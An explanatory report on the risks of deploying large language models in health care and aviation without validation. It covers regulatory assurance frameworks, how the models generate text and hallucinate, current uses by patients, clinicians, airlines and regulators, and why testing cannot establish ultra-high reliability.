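# Large language models in health care and aviation: the risks of deploying them without validation

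## How health care and aviation approve safety-related software, and what a language model is

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text. It produces an answer piece by piece, usually with some randomness. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products built on such models. Anyone can ask them a medical or technical question, and companies are also building the models into tools for hospitals and airlines.

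Health care and aviation both expect the maker of a safety-related product to show that it does its job safely before people rely on it. Engineers use the term "assurance" for the evidence and argument the maker presents. Both sectors developed their assurance methods for pumps, scanners, autopilots and conventional software, where the maker can write down in advance what the product should do.

### Intended use, verification and validation

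Intended use is the maker's statement of what a product is for, who will use it and in what conditions. It largely determines which rules apply. An LLM sold as a general writing assistant is usually not a medical device, even if doctors paste patient notes into it, but the same model probably is one if the company advertises it for detecting sepsis.

In aviation, a system's intended function similarly determines how much proof of safety it needs. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, explains how to show that the systems of large airplanes are safe. A passenger entertainment system needs little more than proof that it cannot disturb important equipment or endanger anyone on board. That could be enough for a chatbot that recommends films, but not for one that advises pilots on where to divert.

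Verification means checking that a system meets its written requirements. Validation means checking that it does what its users need, safely, in the conditions of real use. For example, software that looks for strokes on brain scans might be required to return a result within two minutes and to find at least 95 percent of the strokes in 500 scans that specialists have already read. To verify the software, the maker runs it on those scans and checks whether it meets both requirements. Validating it requires finding out whether emergency doctors on a night shift, using their own hospital's scanner, treat patients sooner and no less safely with the software than without it. Software that meets its requirements can still fail validation, for instance by raising so many false alarms that doctors start to ignore them.

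An aircraft's stall warning, for example, alerts pilots that the wing is about to lose lift. Verification checks that the warning sounds at the specified margin, while validation checks that this margin gives a busy crew enough time to notice the warning and recover. In its guidance, the FAA uses "validate" slightly more narrowly, to mean checking that the requirements are complete and correct. But it also tells manufacturers to confirm that a crew will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to act on it in time. For this, the FAA asks for specialist judgement, backed by simulator or flight tests in complex cases, because it does not consider it feasible to quantify crew error.

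### Medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The legal definition in FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator* covers products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. Developers apply this definition to each software function separately, so one app can contain both device and non-device functions. According to FDA's *Step 1*, they start by identifying the intended use, including any disease and the patient population.

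The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also treats software as a device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or treatment. General-purpose software is not a device, even when people use it in a hospital. For most products above the lowest risk class, a certification organisation called a notified body checks the manufacturer's evidence. In the United States, the FDA does this review itself.

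FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* sets out three risk classes. Class I devices present minimal potential for harm; an elastic bandage, for example, normally needs no review before sale. Class II devices carry moderate risk. Class III devices sustain or support life, go inside the body as implants, or present a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. There are three main routes to market:

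- **510(k):** the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate, in its intended use, technology and, where needed, tested performance.
- **De Novo:** the maker of a new kind of device with no predicate shows that the controls for class I or II are enough to give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.
- **Premarket approval:** the maker of a class III device provides valid scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness for the intended use, the most stringent of the three demands.

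According to FDA training slides, a device authorized through De Novo can then serve as the predicate for later 510(k)s. The first product of a new type can therefore have a large effect on how later ones are reviewed.

Premarket approval requires clinical evidence, but according to the FDA only some 510(k) and De Novo submissions do, so some devices are cleared without a study in patients. Makers of class II and III devices must also follow the design and development clause of ISO 13485, an international quality standard, which requires both verification and validation. Registering a company and listing its device with the FDA does not mean that the FDA has approved either one.

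### Aircraft systems and their software

Aviation regulators start with the ways an airplane could fail. The manufacturer lists what could go wrong with each function of the airplane, works out the effect on the aircraft and the people in it, and grades each "failure condition" by severity. The more severe the condition, the rarer it has to be.

The grade also sets the development assurance level, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop the system. According to the FAA, these levels are needed because exhaustive testing, which engineers once used to find design mistakes, still works only for simple systems. A complex system has too many possible states to test, or states that nobody can list. So the manufacturer controls the development process, most strictly where a mistake would do the most harm. FAA (2011) guidance has the manufacturer propose and justify the levels for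 functions and components.

The usual standard for software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. The table matches the FAA's failure grades with the DO-178C levels. An objective is something the developer must show, for example that the code complies with its requirements.

| Failure grade | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
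|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | E | 0 |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less | D | 26 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margin or more work, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C | 62 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or death or serious injury of a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less | B | 69 |
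| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | About 1 in 1 billion or less | A | 71 |

In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument behind these objectives level by level. At level D the developer shows that the software's high-level requirements properly reflect what the aircraft system needs, and that the finished program meets them and copes with abnormal inputs. At level C the developer also writes detailed low-level requirements, checks the source code against them, and shows that the tests have run every statement in the code. At level B the tests must also take every decision both ways, and for many objectives someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

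Level A adds only two objectives, but it raises the number that require this independence from 18 to 30. Tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the code reads "lower the nose when speed is low and the autopilot is on", a tester has to vary the speed alone and then the autopilot alone. All of this depends on code that a person can read and trace, line by line, to a requirement.

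Holloway and Graydon argue that critics of DO-178C often overlook that the standard establishes only that software is correct, meaning that it meets its requirements. Correct software is safe only if those requirements include everything needed for safety, which a separate process must ensure. They also found that the standard and its supporting documents rarely explain why meeting a given set of objectives should be enough.

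Manufacturers may propose an alternative to DO-178C, which FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls an acceptable means of compliance, but not the only one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same position in its counterpart document, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), and adds that any alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety. Both documents cover only software that is part of the aircraft, so they don't apply to an assistant on a mechanic's laptop.

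### One in a billion

The figure of one per billion flight hours is a limit for each catastrophic failure condition, though people often quote it as a target for accidents. The FAA traces it to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left one per ten million hours for all system failures. Checking that total directly was impractical, so the authority assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or one per billion flight hours.

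So the figure applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, as an average per flight hour. If a thousand airplanes of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they log 90 million hours in total. A condition that just meets the limit would then have about a 9 percent chance of ever occurring in the fleet. This fits the FAA's qualitative description of an event that it does not expect in the entire life of all airplanes of the type.

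No single failure can be allowed to cause a catastrophe, however improbable it is, and a calculated probability does not count if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA also accepts failure probabilities only for causes that engineers can control statistically. They can measure how quickly a valve wears out, but a software mistake is in the code from the start and causes errors whenever certain inputs trigger it, not at random. Regulators therefore ask for a level of rigour in software development rather than a failure rate.

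### How a language model produces text

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. *Safety from the Systems to Patient Levels* (Bitterman, 2024), a physician's presentation to an FDA advisory committee, illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The cat jumped on the", which might continue with "tree", "mouse" or "couch". The same procedure can complete a definition of the blood-brain barrier, and it produces the intermediate steps that many current models write out before they answer.

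The probabilities come from training, which Bitterman divided into three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and picks up the text's biases along with its facts. Instruction tuning then trains it on tasks such as summarising a clinic note. In preference tuning, people choose between answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer, although they can prefer an answer that is wrong.

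The same question can get different answers because the software usually draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature (T) controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. The probability of a token with score s is proportional to exp(s/T). If "couch" has a 60 percent chance at T = 1, "tree" 30 percent and "mouse" 10 percent, then at T = 0.5 the chances become about 78, 20 and 2 percent. When T is near zero, the software picks "couch" almost every time.

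Small chances of picking a less likely token add up over a long answer. If the most likely token has a 95 percent chance at each of 100 steps, the software will choose it all 100 times in only about 0.6 percent of runs. Once the software picks a different token, it chooses every later token based on the changed text. Often this changes only the wording, but sometimes it also changes the advice.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness but not other sources of variation. Tiny rounding differences on busy servers can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Bitterman also warned that small changes in a question's wording can change the output considerably, and that providers may update a model without its users knowing.

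### Hallucination and retrieval

Hallucination is fluent output that is false or has no support in the material the model was given. It might be an invented journal article, or an allergy in a discharge summary that is not in the patient's record. It arises from ordinary generation, because the model ranks tokens by how well they fit the text so far and does not separately check whether the resulting sentence is true. A plausible but wrong tightening torque for a bolt has the same form as the right one. Training has made many models more accurate and more likely to express uncertainty, but it does not guarantee that their output is true. Bitterman, who used the term confabulation, pointed out that slight distortions may be worse than complete fabrications because they are harder to spot.

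Retrieval-augmented generation is a common remedy. A developer splits a collection of documents, such as the maintenance manuals for a fleet, into passages and indexes them. When a mechanic asks a question, a search program finds the passages that match it best and gives them to the model with the question. The model writes its answer from that text. The operator can keep the collection current without retraining the model, and the mechanic can check the answer against the cited passage.

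Answers can still be wrong when a model uses retrieval. The search may return the procedure for a different variant of the aircraft, or miss a warning printed two pages earlier. If the collection holds a superseded revision, the model may repeat it faithfully. Even when the search returns the right passage, the model can drop a "not", merge two steps, or fill a gap with something from its training. The model still generates the answer token by token, and the citation that now comes with it may make a reader less inclined to check.

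### Predictive and generative AI

Most of the AI that regulators have approved in the two sectors is narrow and predictive. It takes one defined kind of input and returns a score, a label or a number. In health care, the typical product reads a medical image and flags a suspected finding. Aviation guidance has developed around similar systems. The worked examples in Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper* on machine learning, which are illustrations and not approvals, include a camera-based landing aid, a predictor of climb and descent rates, and a tool for planning corrosion inspections. Issue 02 left LLMs to later issues.

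An LLM is generative, meaning that it produces new text. It can respond to anything a person types and produce anything that language can express. One model can summarise a chart, translate a leaflet and suggest a diagnosis in the same conversation, regardless of what its maker intended. The company that sells the product often relies on a foundation model, a general-purpose model built by another company, and may have no access to the training data and no control over updates.

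The requirement for the stroke detector fitted into one sentence. Bitterman's slides give an example of a more typical job for an LLM, which is answering a patient who has had hot flashes and night sweats for a week and asks how likely it is that the prostate cancer treatment is the cause, and what to do. Several quite different replies would be acceptable, and a dangerous one could look very similar to them.

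## Where language models are used or proposed in the two sectors

Patients and doctors already use LLMs every day. In aviation, most of the uses companies have disclosed are on the ground and involve maintenance records and technical documents. AI help for pilots is still being researched and demonstrated. Regulators in both sectors have also started using LLMs.

Much of the public information comes from the companies that make or sell the products. In their announcements, these companies don't always say whether a tool is in daily use, on trial or only planned.

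### Health questions from the public

The largest published figures are for ChatGPT. When OpenAI announced a dedicated health section in January 2026, it said that over 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. By July the company's figure had risen about 30 percent, to over 300 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

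Smithsonian Magazine's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Health can understand users' medical data* also cites an OpenAI report that more than 40 million people ask health questions each day. Together with the January weekly figure, this suggests that people who ask in a given week do so on little more than one day, on average.

OpenAI based the January figure on its own analysis of conversations with identifying details removed, and outsiders cannot repeat that analysis without the same data. The "health and wellness" category could include a question about a running plan as well as one about chest pain, so the figures do not show how many people act on advice that could hurt them.

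ChatGPT's health section lets people connect their medical records and wellness apps to the chatbot. OpenAI announced it on 7 January (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026) and began opening it to US adults on 23 July (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) pointed out that many people were already uploading test results to the ordinary chatbot and asking it about symptoms.

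OpenAI says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and presents it as a way to get help with everyday questions and prepare for medical conversations. A user can still upload a blood test and ask whether to see a doctor. If the user has connected their records, the answer can address their own kidney result rather than kidneys in general. This could make the answer more useful, but it also gives the user more reason to act on it.

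People also use general chatbots for emotional support, and some companies sell chatbots designed for it, usually as wellness products. The service may consist only of conversation with the model, with no therapist to notice if a user hints at suicide and the model misses it.

### Tools for clinicians

Note-taking tools, often called ambient scribes, are in routine use and are sold by companies such as Microsoft and Abridge. Software records and transcribes the consultation, and an LLM drafts the clinical note from the transcript. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft and sign it. If the patient says "I stopped taking the blood thinner" but the draft lists it as a current medicine and the doctor misses the error, the next doctor may plan an operation as if the patient were still taking it.

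A record summary condenses text already in the patient's chart. A doctor with five minutes before seeing a new patient might get one page to read instead of several hundred. Checking that page properly can mean reading much of the chart, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Omissions are harder to notice than false statements because the missing information isn't on the page.

Clinicians also put medical questions directly to LLMs, through general chatbots and through products made for them, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced better clinical answers for care teams and "computer-use agents" that work across health care software, in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*. These agents are models that operate ordinary programs, for instance by clicking buttons and filling in forms. A clinician can read a chatbot's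 answer and ignore it, but an agent may change something in another system before anyone checks.

In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic renews some routine prescriptions. Doctors review the early renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system can renew prescriptions without a doctor deciding each case. Most renewals are uneventful, but there is a risk to patients whose kidneys have worsened since the last prescription or who have started another medicine that interacts with the one being renewed.

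### Maintenance and technical documents in aviation

Lufthansa Group has explored an LLM-based assistant to help find the cause of a fault, and presented the work at an EASA conference in August 2025. EASA (2025) described the work as an "investigation" under an Innovation Partnership Contract, which lets a company explore a real-life application together with the agency. It is therefore a trial involving the regulator, not an approved product.

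The group's maintenance company, Lufthansa Technik, already sells a less ambitious tool called Technical Repetitives Examination. Mechanics and pilots describe defects in logbooks in their own words, so the same fault can appear under several descriptions. According to Aviation Week's *Lufthansa Technik Debuts Aviatar's First AI Tool*, the tool assigns each entry to the right chapter of the industry's standard numbering of aircraft systems and shows which defects recur. Lufthansa Technik says that generative AI helps prepare and structure the data. If the software puts three reports of the same leaking valve under different headings, engineers may treat them as unrelated.

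Lufthansa has also considered using an LLM on notices to pilots, which announce hazards and changes such as closed runways and broken navigation aids in heavily abbreviated text. According to Lufthansa Group, staff at a company hackathon identified converting these notices into machine-readable form as a suitable task. The group also described a ChatGPT-based assistant, then being built, to help cargo staff find the rules for shipments such as medicines and live animals.

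On 28 May 2026 Airbus signed an agreement with Mistral AI, a French company that develops LLMs. Airbus (2026) will license all of Mistral's products and can run the models on its own computers, which matters for confidential and military work. The companies listed "potential areas" for collaboration and said that some work had begun, without specifying which. The list includes:

- automating the production of technical documents for airplanes and helicopters
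- supporting engineers during development, testing and certification
- exploring AI models on board aircraft and spacecraft, for example to recognise objects automatically.

Only the last of these would put a model on the aircraft, and recognising objects may not require an LLM. In June an Airbus AI specialist named documentation and pilot assistance as the first applications, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*. For pilot assistance, the specialist was describing a plan.

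Small private aircraft are a separate market. Siff (2026), in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, found more than a dozen companies working on AI-related cockpit products, some of which are already on sale. One company he covers, PlaneDNA, digitises and analyses maintenance records. Others use cameras to spot hazards or are developing automated flight, and have little to do with language.

### Aids for pilots, safety analysts and certification engineers

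In September 2026 EASA held a contest for AI applications at its annual AI conference in Cologne. The agency chose 10 finalists from 50 entries, and attendees voted for the medals. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes three of the finalists.

FOR-DEC AI, from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, is a decision aid for the cockpit. FOR-DEC is a method airlines teach for working through a problem in flight: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. The software helps the crew organise information, compare options and see where they are uncertain. For example, if a passenger falls ill over the ocean, the crew may have to choose between a closer airport with poor weather and one 40 minutes further away with a better hospital. Kairós says the pilot remains the decision-maker and the crew can trace the system's reasoning. But the crew can only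 choose well if the list of options is complete and the weather information is current.

Another finalist analyses aviation safety reports, the accounts that pilots, mechanics and controllers file when something goes wrong or nearly does. An airline can receive far more of them than its analysts can compare by hand. The third, Xcert AI, helps engineers with certification, where a company must identify every requirement that applies to its product and show that the product meets each one.

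Ryan describes all three as AI systems but does not say whether they use LLMs, although the last two involve a lot of text. EASA was examining the entries as examples of what the industry is building, so a place in the final is not an approval.

### What aviation professionals think of AI

EASA surveyed aviation professionals about their attitudes to AI. It presented eight hypothetical scenarios and asked respondents how comfortable they would be with each, how far they would trust it and whether they would accept it. The average rating was 4.4 out of 7. Aerospace Testing International reports that there were 231 respondents and dates the survey to January 2024, although EASA uses 2024/2025 in the title of the results.

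In its press release, EASA described the result, 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, as "cautious optimism". On the page that presents its study, *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, EASA treated the same score as a sign of uncertainty about whether AI is ethically sound. The second reading seems more accurate, since the middle of the scale is 4.

About two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one of the eight scenarios. Even low opposition to each scenario could produce that share, since a rejection rate of 13 percent per scenario would be enough if people rejected each one independently. Respondents worried about AI's performance limits, data protection, accountability, safety, and people losing skills as AI takes over tasks. A strong majority wanted regulators to supervise AI.

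The questions were about AI-based systems in general, so the answers do not show what professionals think of LLMs or how many already use one at work.

### Use inside the authorities

The FDA launched Elsa, an LLM-based assistant for its staff, in June 2025. Its early tasks included summarising reports of side effects, comparing product labels, reviewing plans for clinical studies and identifying sites to inspect. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that some staff found that Elsa invented studies or misrepresented research. The FDA later switched the underlying model from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini.

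In late 2025 the FDA said that more than 70 percent of its staff used Elsa voluntarily, according to its internal data. It also gave all employees access to optional AI agents for tasks including premarket review, inspections and postmarket surveillance. In April 2026 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a House committee that over 90 percent of FDA reviewers were using AI tools, as the law firm Hogan Lovells reported in *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers the use of Elsa among all staff and the second covers the use of any AI tool among reviewers.

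In May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and began connecting it to a new platform that combines more than 40 sources of application and submission data. Staff used to upload documents to each chat, but can now start to query the agency's data directly. The FDA says that human experts verify all inputs, analyses and uses of the output.

That describes the procedure but not how often the experts catch a mistake. Athni doubts that the agency will always have enough staff to do the checking, since the government dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 before rehiring some. He also warns that reviewers who see less of the original evidence may gradually get worse at spotting errors in a summary of it.

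By July 2026, turnover among the FDA's leaders had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Following an executive order, the agency's pages now use "Super Intelligence" for the same systems they used to call artificial intelligence (FDA, 2026).

In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, planned to draft regulations with Gemini. The report drew on department records and interviews with six staff members. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told staff that the model could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing. The sample it produced looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one staff member recalled that the text of the regulation itself seemed to be missing.

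According to meeting notes that ProPublica saw, the department's top lawyer said, "We want good enough." One anonymous staff member, the only source for the claim, told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an FAA rule, which was unpublished at the time. The department did not respond to ProPublica's questions. A draft rule has to pass several reviews before it takes effect. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law, thought it made sense to try such tools, but with a lot of scepticism.

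On 19 November 2026 the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said the agency was also exploring AI to help certify new kinds of aircraft, such as electric air taxis (Daleo, *Bedford*, 2026). This is separate from SMART, the AI-based traffic-planning tool the FAA already uses. If Bedford's idea goes ahead, a manufacturer could prepare its evidence with one AI tool and the FAA could examine it with another. The FAA's check would then be less independent than it looks, particularly if both tools relied on the same foundation model.

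### Comparing the uses

The table starts with the uses where a single error could most directly harm a patient or endanger a flight. In later rows, more people and procedures could stop an error before it causes harm. "In service" means that people can already use the tool outside a trial. The last column covers approval of the tool itself, because a regulator may oversee a hospital or airline without examining the software its staff use.

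| Use | Status | What an unnoticed error could do | Who checks the output | Does a safety regulator approve the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription renewal | Trial in Utah | Continue a medicine that has become dangerous | Doctors at first, then not every case | The state permits the trial |
| Consumer health chatbot | In service | Persuade someone to delay urgent care | Usually only the user | Generally no |
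| Emotional support or therapy chatbot | In service | Miss a risk of suicide | Usually only the user | Generally no |
| Cockpit decision aid | Demonstrated | Lead a crew to a worse airport | The crew | Installed equipment would need approval |
| Agent working in health software | Announced November 2026 | Put wrong information into a record | Depends on the hospital's set-up | Depends on the task |
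| Clinical question answering | In service | Suggest a wrong dose or diagnosis | The clinician | Depends on intended use, often no |
| Consultation notes and record summaries | In service | Hide an allergy or list a wrong medicine | The clinician | Generally no |
| Maintenance troubleshooting | Trial | Leave a fault in place | The mechanic, against the approved manual | Generally no, for software on the ground |
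| Converting notices to pilots | Proposed | Drop a runway closure | Not yet decided | Not yet clear |
| Sorting logbook entries | In service | Hide a repeated defect | Maintenance engineers | Generally no |
| Writing technical documents | Planned or beginning | Put a wrong step in a manual for a whole fleet | Engineers and technical writers | No, though regulators approve some of the documents |
| Certification aids | Demonstrated or planned | Overlook a requirement | The company's engineers, then the authority | No |
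| Analysing safety reports | Demonstrated | Overlook a growing hazard | Safety analysts | No |
| FDA staff assistant | In service | Leave a danger out of a review | FDA reviewers | No outside approval |
| Drafting transport rules | Reported plan | Leave a gap in a safety rule | Officials and public commenters | No |

Regulators approve few of these tools, and consumer chatbots, the most widely used, are among the least checked. For most of the rest, safety depends on a professional reading the output and noticing mistakes. The uses at the bottom of the table can also cause harm, because a mistake in a maintenance manual or a regulation can affect every aircraft it covers, whereas a mistake in a chatbot's answer affects one person.

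### How a general-purpose tool reaches a safety-related task

Suppose an airline buys a general writing assistant for its offices. The seller makes no claims about flight safety, so it has no reason to approach an aviation regulator. A dispatcher, who prepares the information that pilots need before departure, gets access to the assistant and finds that it is good at shortening long emails.

A busy dispatcher pastes 40 notices about a destination airport into a language model and asks for the important ones. The model's summary leaves out a notice that the landing guidance on one runway is out of service. The summary goes at the top of the crew's briefing, and they plan their fuel assuming they can land there in fog.

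Nobody in this example avoided an approval process. The maker never changed the intended use, the airline bought office software, and the dispatcher was trying to help the crew. The airline could forbid such use, but a ban only works if staff follow it. The crew would normally still have the full set of notices, which helps only if they read past the summary.

The same thing can happen on a hospital ward. A nurse who uses the hospital's general assistant to tidy up a handover note has given it a clinical task, even if the hospital bought it for letters and meeting minutes. If the assistant omits the instruction to repeat a blood test at midnight, the night shift will not know the test is due.

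Updates can also give a tool a larger role in decisions that affect safety. Lufthansa Technik expects its logbook tool to eventually generate troubleshooting recommendations. The tool now helps engineers see that a valve keeps failing, and after that update it would also suggest what to do about it. A customer that judged the first version low-risk would have to notice the change and reassess the risk.

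## Why the usual methods of proof do not fit language models

To get an aviation authority to approve the dispatcher's assistant for summarising notices to pilots, its maker would first have to write down what a correct summary contains. An engineer cannot test the requirement "include every notice that matters to this flight", because whether a notice matters depends on the aircraft, the weather, the fuel and the other notices. A closed taxiway is trivial on most days, but it matters if it is the only route a large aircraft can take to the open runway.

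### Requirements and code

Verification can only be as good as the list of requirements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) reports that DO-178C, aviation's usual software standard, requires each requirement to be unambiguous and verifiable, among other things. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that for general-purpose LLM systems it is hard to specify what a correct answer is and equally hard to check for one.

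Developers can write useful partial requirements, such as "never omit a runway closure" or "never give a dose above the stated maximum". But an answer can meet them all and still be dangerous, and nobody knows how many more requirements would be needed to rule that out.

Traceability is the next step that fails for language models. At DO-178C's strictest level, engineers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace each piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it. Code without a requirement counts against the applicant, even if it works.

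The program that runs an LLM is fairly short. It turns the user's text into numbers and combines them with billions of numbers learned in training, called weights. Researchers can link some patterns inside a model to particular concepts, but nobody can point to all the weights that implement a requirement such as "mention runway closures", or remove the weights that serve no requirement.

The rule that tests must run every statement in the code is also of little use for an LLM. Answering a single question runs nearly all of the program's statements, because the model uses much the same calculations for every answer. An engineer could report almost full coverage after one test about hot flashes without having learned anything about how the model handles chest pain.

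### Inputs, outputs and training data

Testers of conventional software cannot try every input, but they can read the code to see which inputs it treats alike. If a warning sounds below 120 knots, they can test speeds just above and just below 120 instead of every possible speed. Testers cannot group an LLM's inputs this way. Even a 100-token message, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, has about 10^470 possible forms. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to list.

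Success on one input also does not guarantee success on a similar one. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that this is a general problem with software. An engineer who has tested a beam under a heavy load can usually infer that it will hold a lighter one, but software can fail on a particular combination of inputs that looks no more demanding than the rest. An LLM that gives the right dose for a 70-kilogram adult may get it wrong when the weight is in pounds, or when the prompt mentions the patient's kidney disease only in the last line.

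An ordinary pass-or-fail test is unreliable for a language model because the model can answer the same question differently each time. If it gives a dangerous answer to a particular question 2 percent of the time, a single run won't show the problem 98 percent of the time, and ten runs won't show it about 82 percent of the time. Setting the model's temperature to zero makes the test more repeatable but does not rule out the dangerous answer.

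Undisclosed training data makes it harder to review how the maker developed the product. For AI in aviation, Zietsman describes a shift from tracing code to tracing where the data and the model came from. A company that builds on someone else's foundation model often cannot provide that history.

The company may also be unable to show that its test was fair. If the test questions were in the training text, the model may reproduce the answers, and its score will overstate how well it does on new cases. Writing new questions and keeping them private largely solves this, but it does not show whether the model learned from a superseded maintenance manual, or from data on very few patients like the ones a hospital treats.

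### When the supplier changes the model

An approval applies to a particular version of a product. Aviation already has rules for a related problem, which is what to do when someone changes a software tool that engineers use to develop or check aircraft software. Zietsman summarises the rules in DO-330, the standard for such tools:

- If the tool, its use and its surroundings are all unchanged, it stays qualified.
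- If only the surroundings have changed, the applicant must show that the new ones are equivalent.
- If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must analyse the effects and requalify whatever they touch.

A hospital or airline that uses an LLM through its supplier's service can rarely do that analysis. The supplier might promise better coding and faster answers in a release note, but it won't say there whether the model's advice on blood thinners has changed. All the weights may be different, so there is no short list of altered lines to inspect.

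Littlewood and Strigini warned that even in conventional software, there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability. They saw only one way to gain high confidence in a fix, which was to run the changed program for a long time without a failure. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues conclude in *HUCAN*, part of a European research project on air traffic management, that AI certification must become a continuous process instead of a single event. That seems right, but each new version would still need enough evidence before people relied on it.

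### How many tests would be enough

A maker that cannot trace a model's behaviour to requirements can still measure how often the model fails. If it fails in a fraction p of cases, its chance of getting through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 percent, about 3/n. So 300 cases without a failure support a claim that the rate is below 1 percent, and a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases. If there is one failure among the n cases, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the 1 in 10,000 claim takes about 47,000 cases.

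A small test can easily miss a serious problem. An error that occurs once in 1,000 cases has about a 61 percent chance of not appearing in a 500-case test (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61). The last column of the table assumes that an expert needs five minutes to judge each answer.

| Failure rate | Clean cases needed to show that the rate is lower | Chance that a 500-case test misses it entirely | Expert time to judge the clean cases |
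|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 0.7% | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 61% | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 95% | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 99.5% | 25,000 hours |

The acceptable rate of dangerous answers depends on the number of users as well as the harm. By July 2026, more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health. If each asked one question and 1 in 10,000 answers was dangerous, ChatGPT would give more than 30,000 dangerous answers a week.

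Testing would have to run for about 3 billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets aviation's one-in-a-billion limit. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

Two papers from 1993 made this argument about conventional software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long a tester would wait, on average, for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The wait would be over a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

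Suppose someone with no prior opinion of a program watches it run for some time without failing. Under Littlewood and Strigini's assumptions, that person should believe there is an even chance that it will run for at least as long again without failing. After a thousand hours without failure, for example, there is an even chance of at least a thousand more. To support a claim about a million hours, the observer would have to believe most of that claim before the test began.

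Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. With one input a day in service and a tenth of a second per test, the expected testing time before a failure falls to 1.3 years. An LLM that a crew consults once a day also receives inputs rarely, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once, but someone has to decide whether each answer is right. At five minutes per answer, checking the same number of tests would take one person about 4,000 years of nonstop reading.

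A second LLM could do the grading much faster, but its mistakes would affect the result. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found a similar difficulty in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, when they returned to their argument about 20 years later. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so it mattered more whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the method of judging the outputs.

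They also objected to readers crediting them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can collect, and for many tasks in health care it is high enough. In 1993 they gave the example of robotic surgery, where humans make enough mistakes that even a moderately dependable robot could often reduce the risk. If doctors leave an allergy out of 1 in 100 notes, a hospital could find out whether a note-taking tool does better by carefully checking a few hundred or a few thousand cases.

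### What the calculation assumes

The most important assumption is that the test cases resemble real use. Suppose a medical chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 10,000 questions about adults and 1 in 100 questions about children. If 5 percent of the test questions concern children, the measured failure rate will be about 0.06 percent. If 30 percent of the questions in real use concern children, the true rate will be about 0.3 percent, roughly five times as high. Adding more test questions in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

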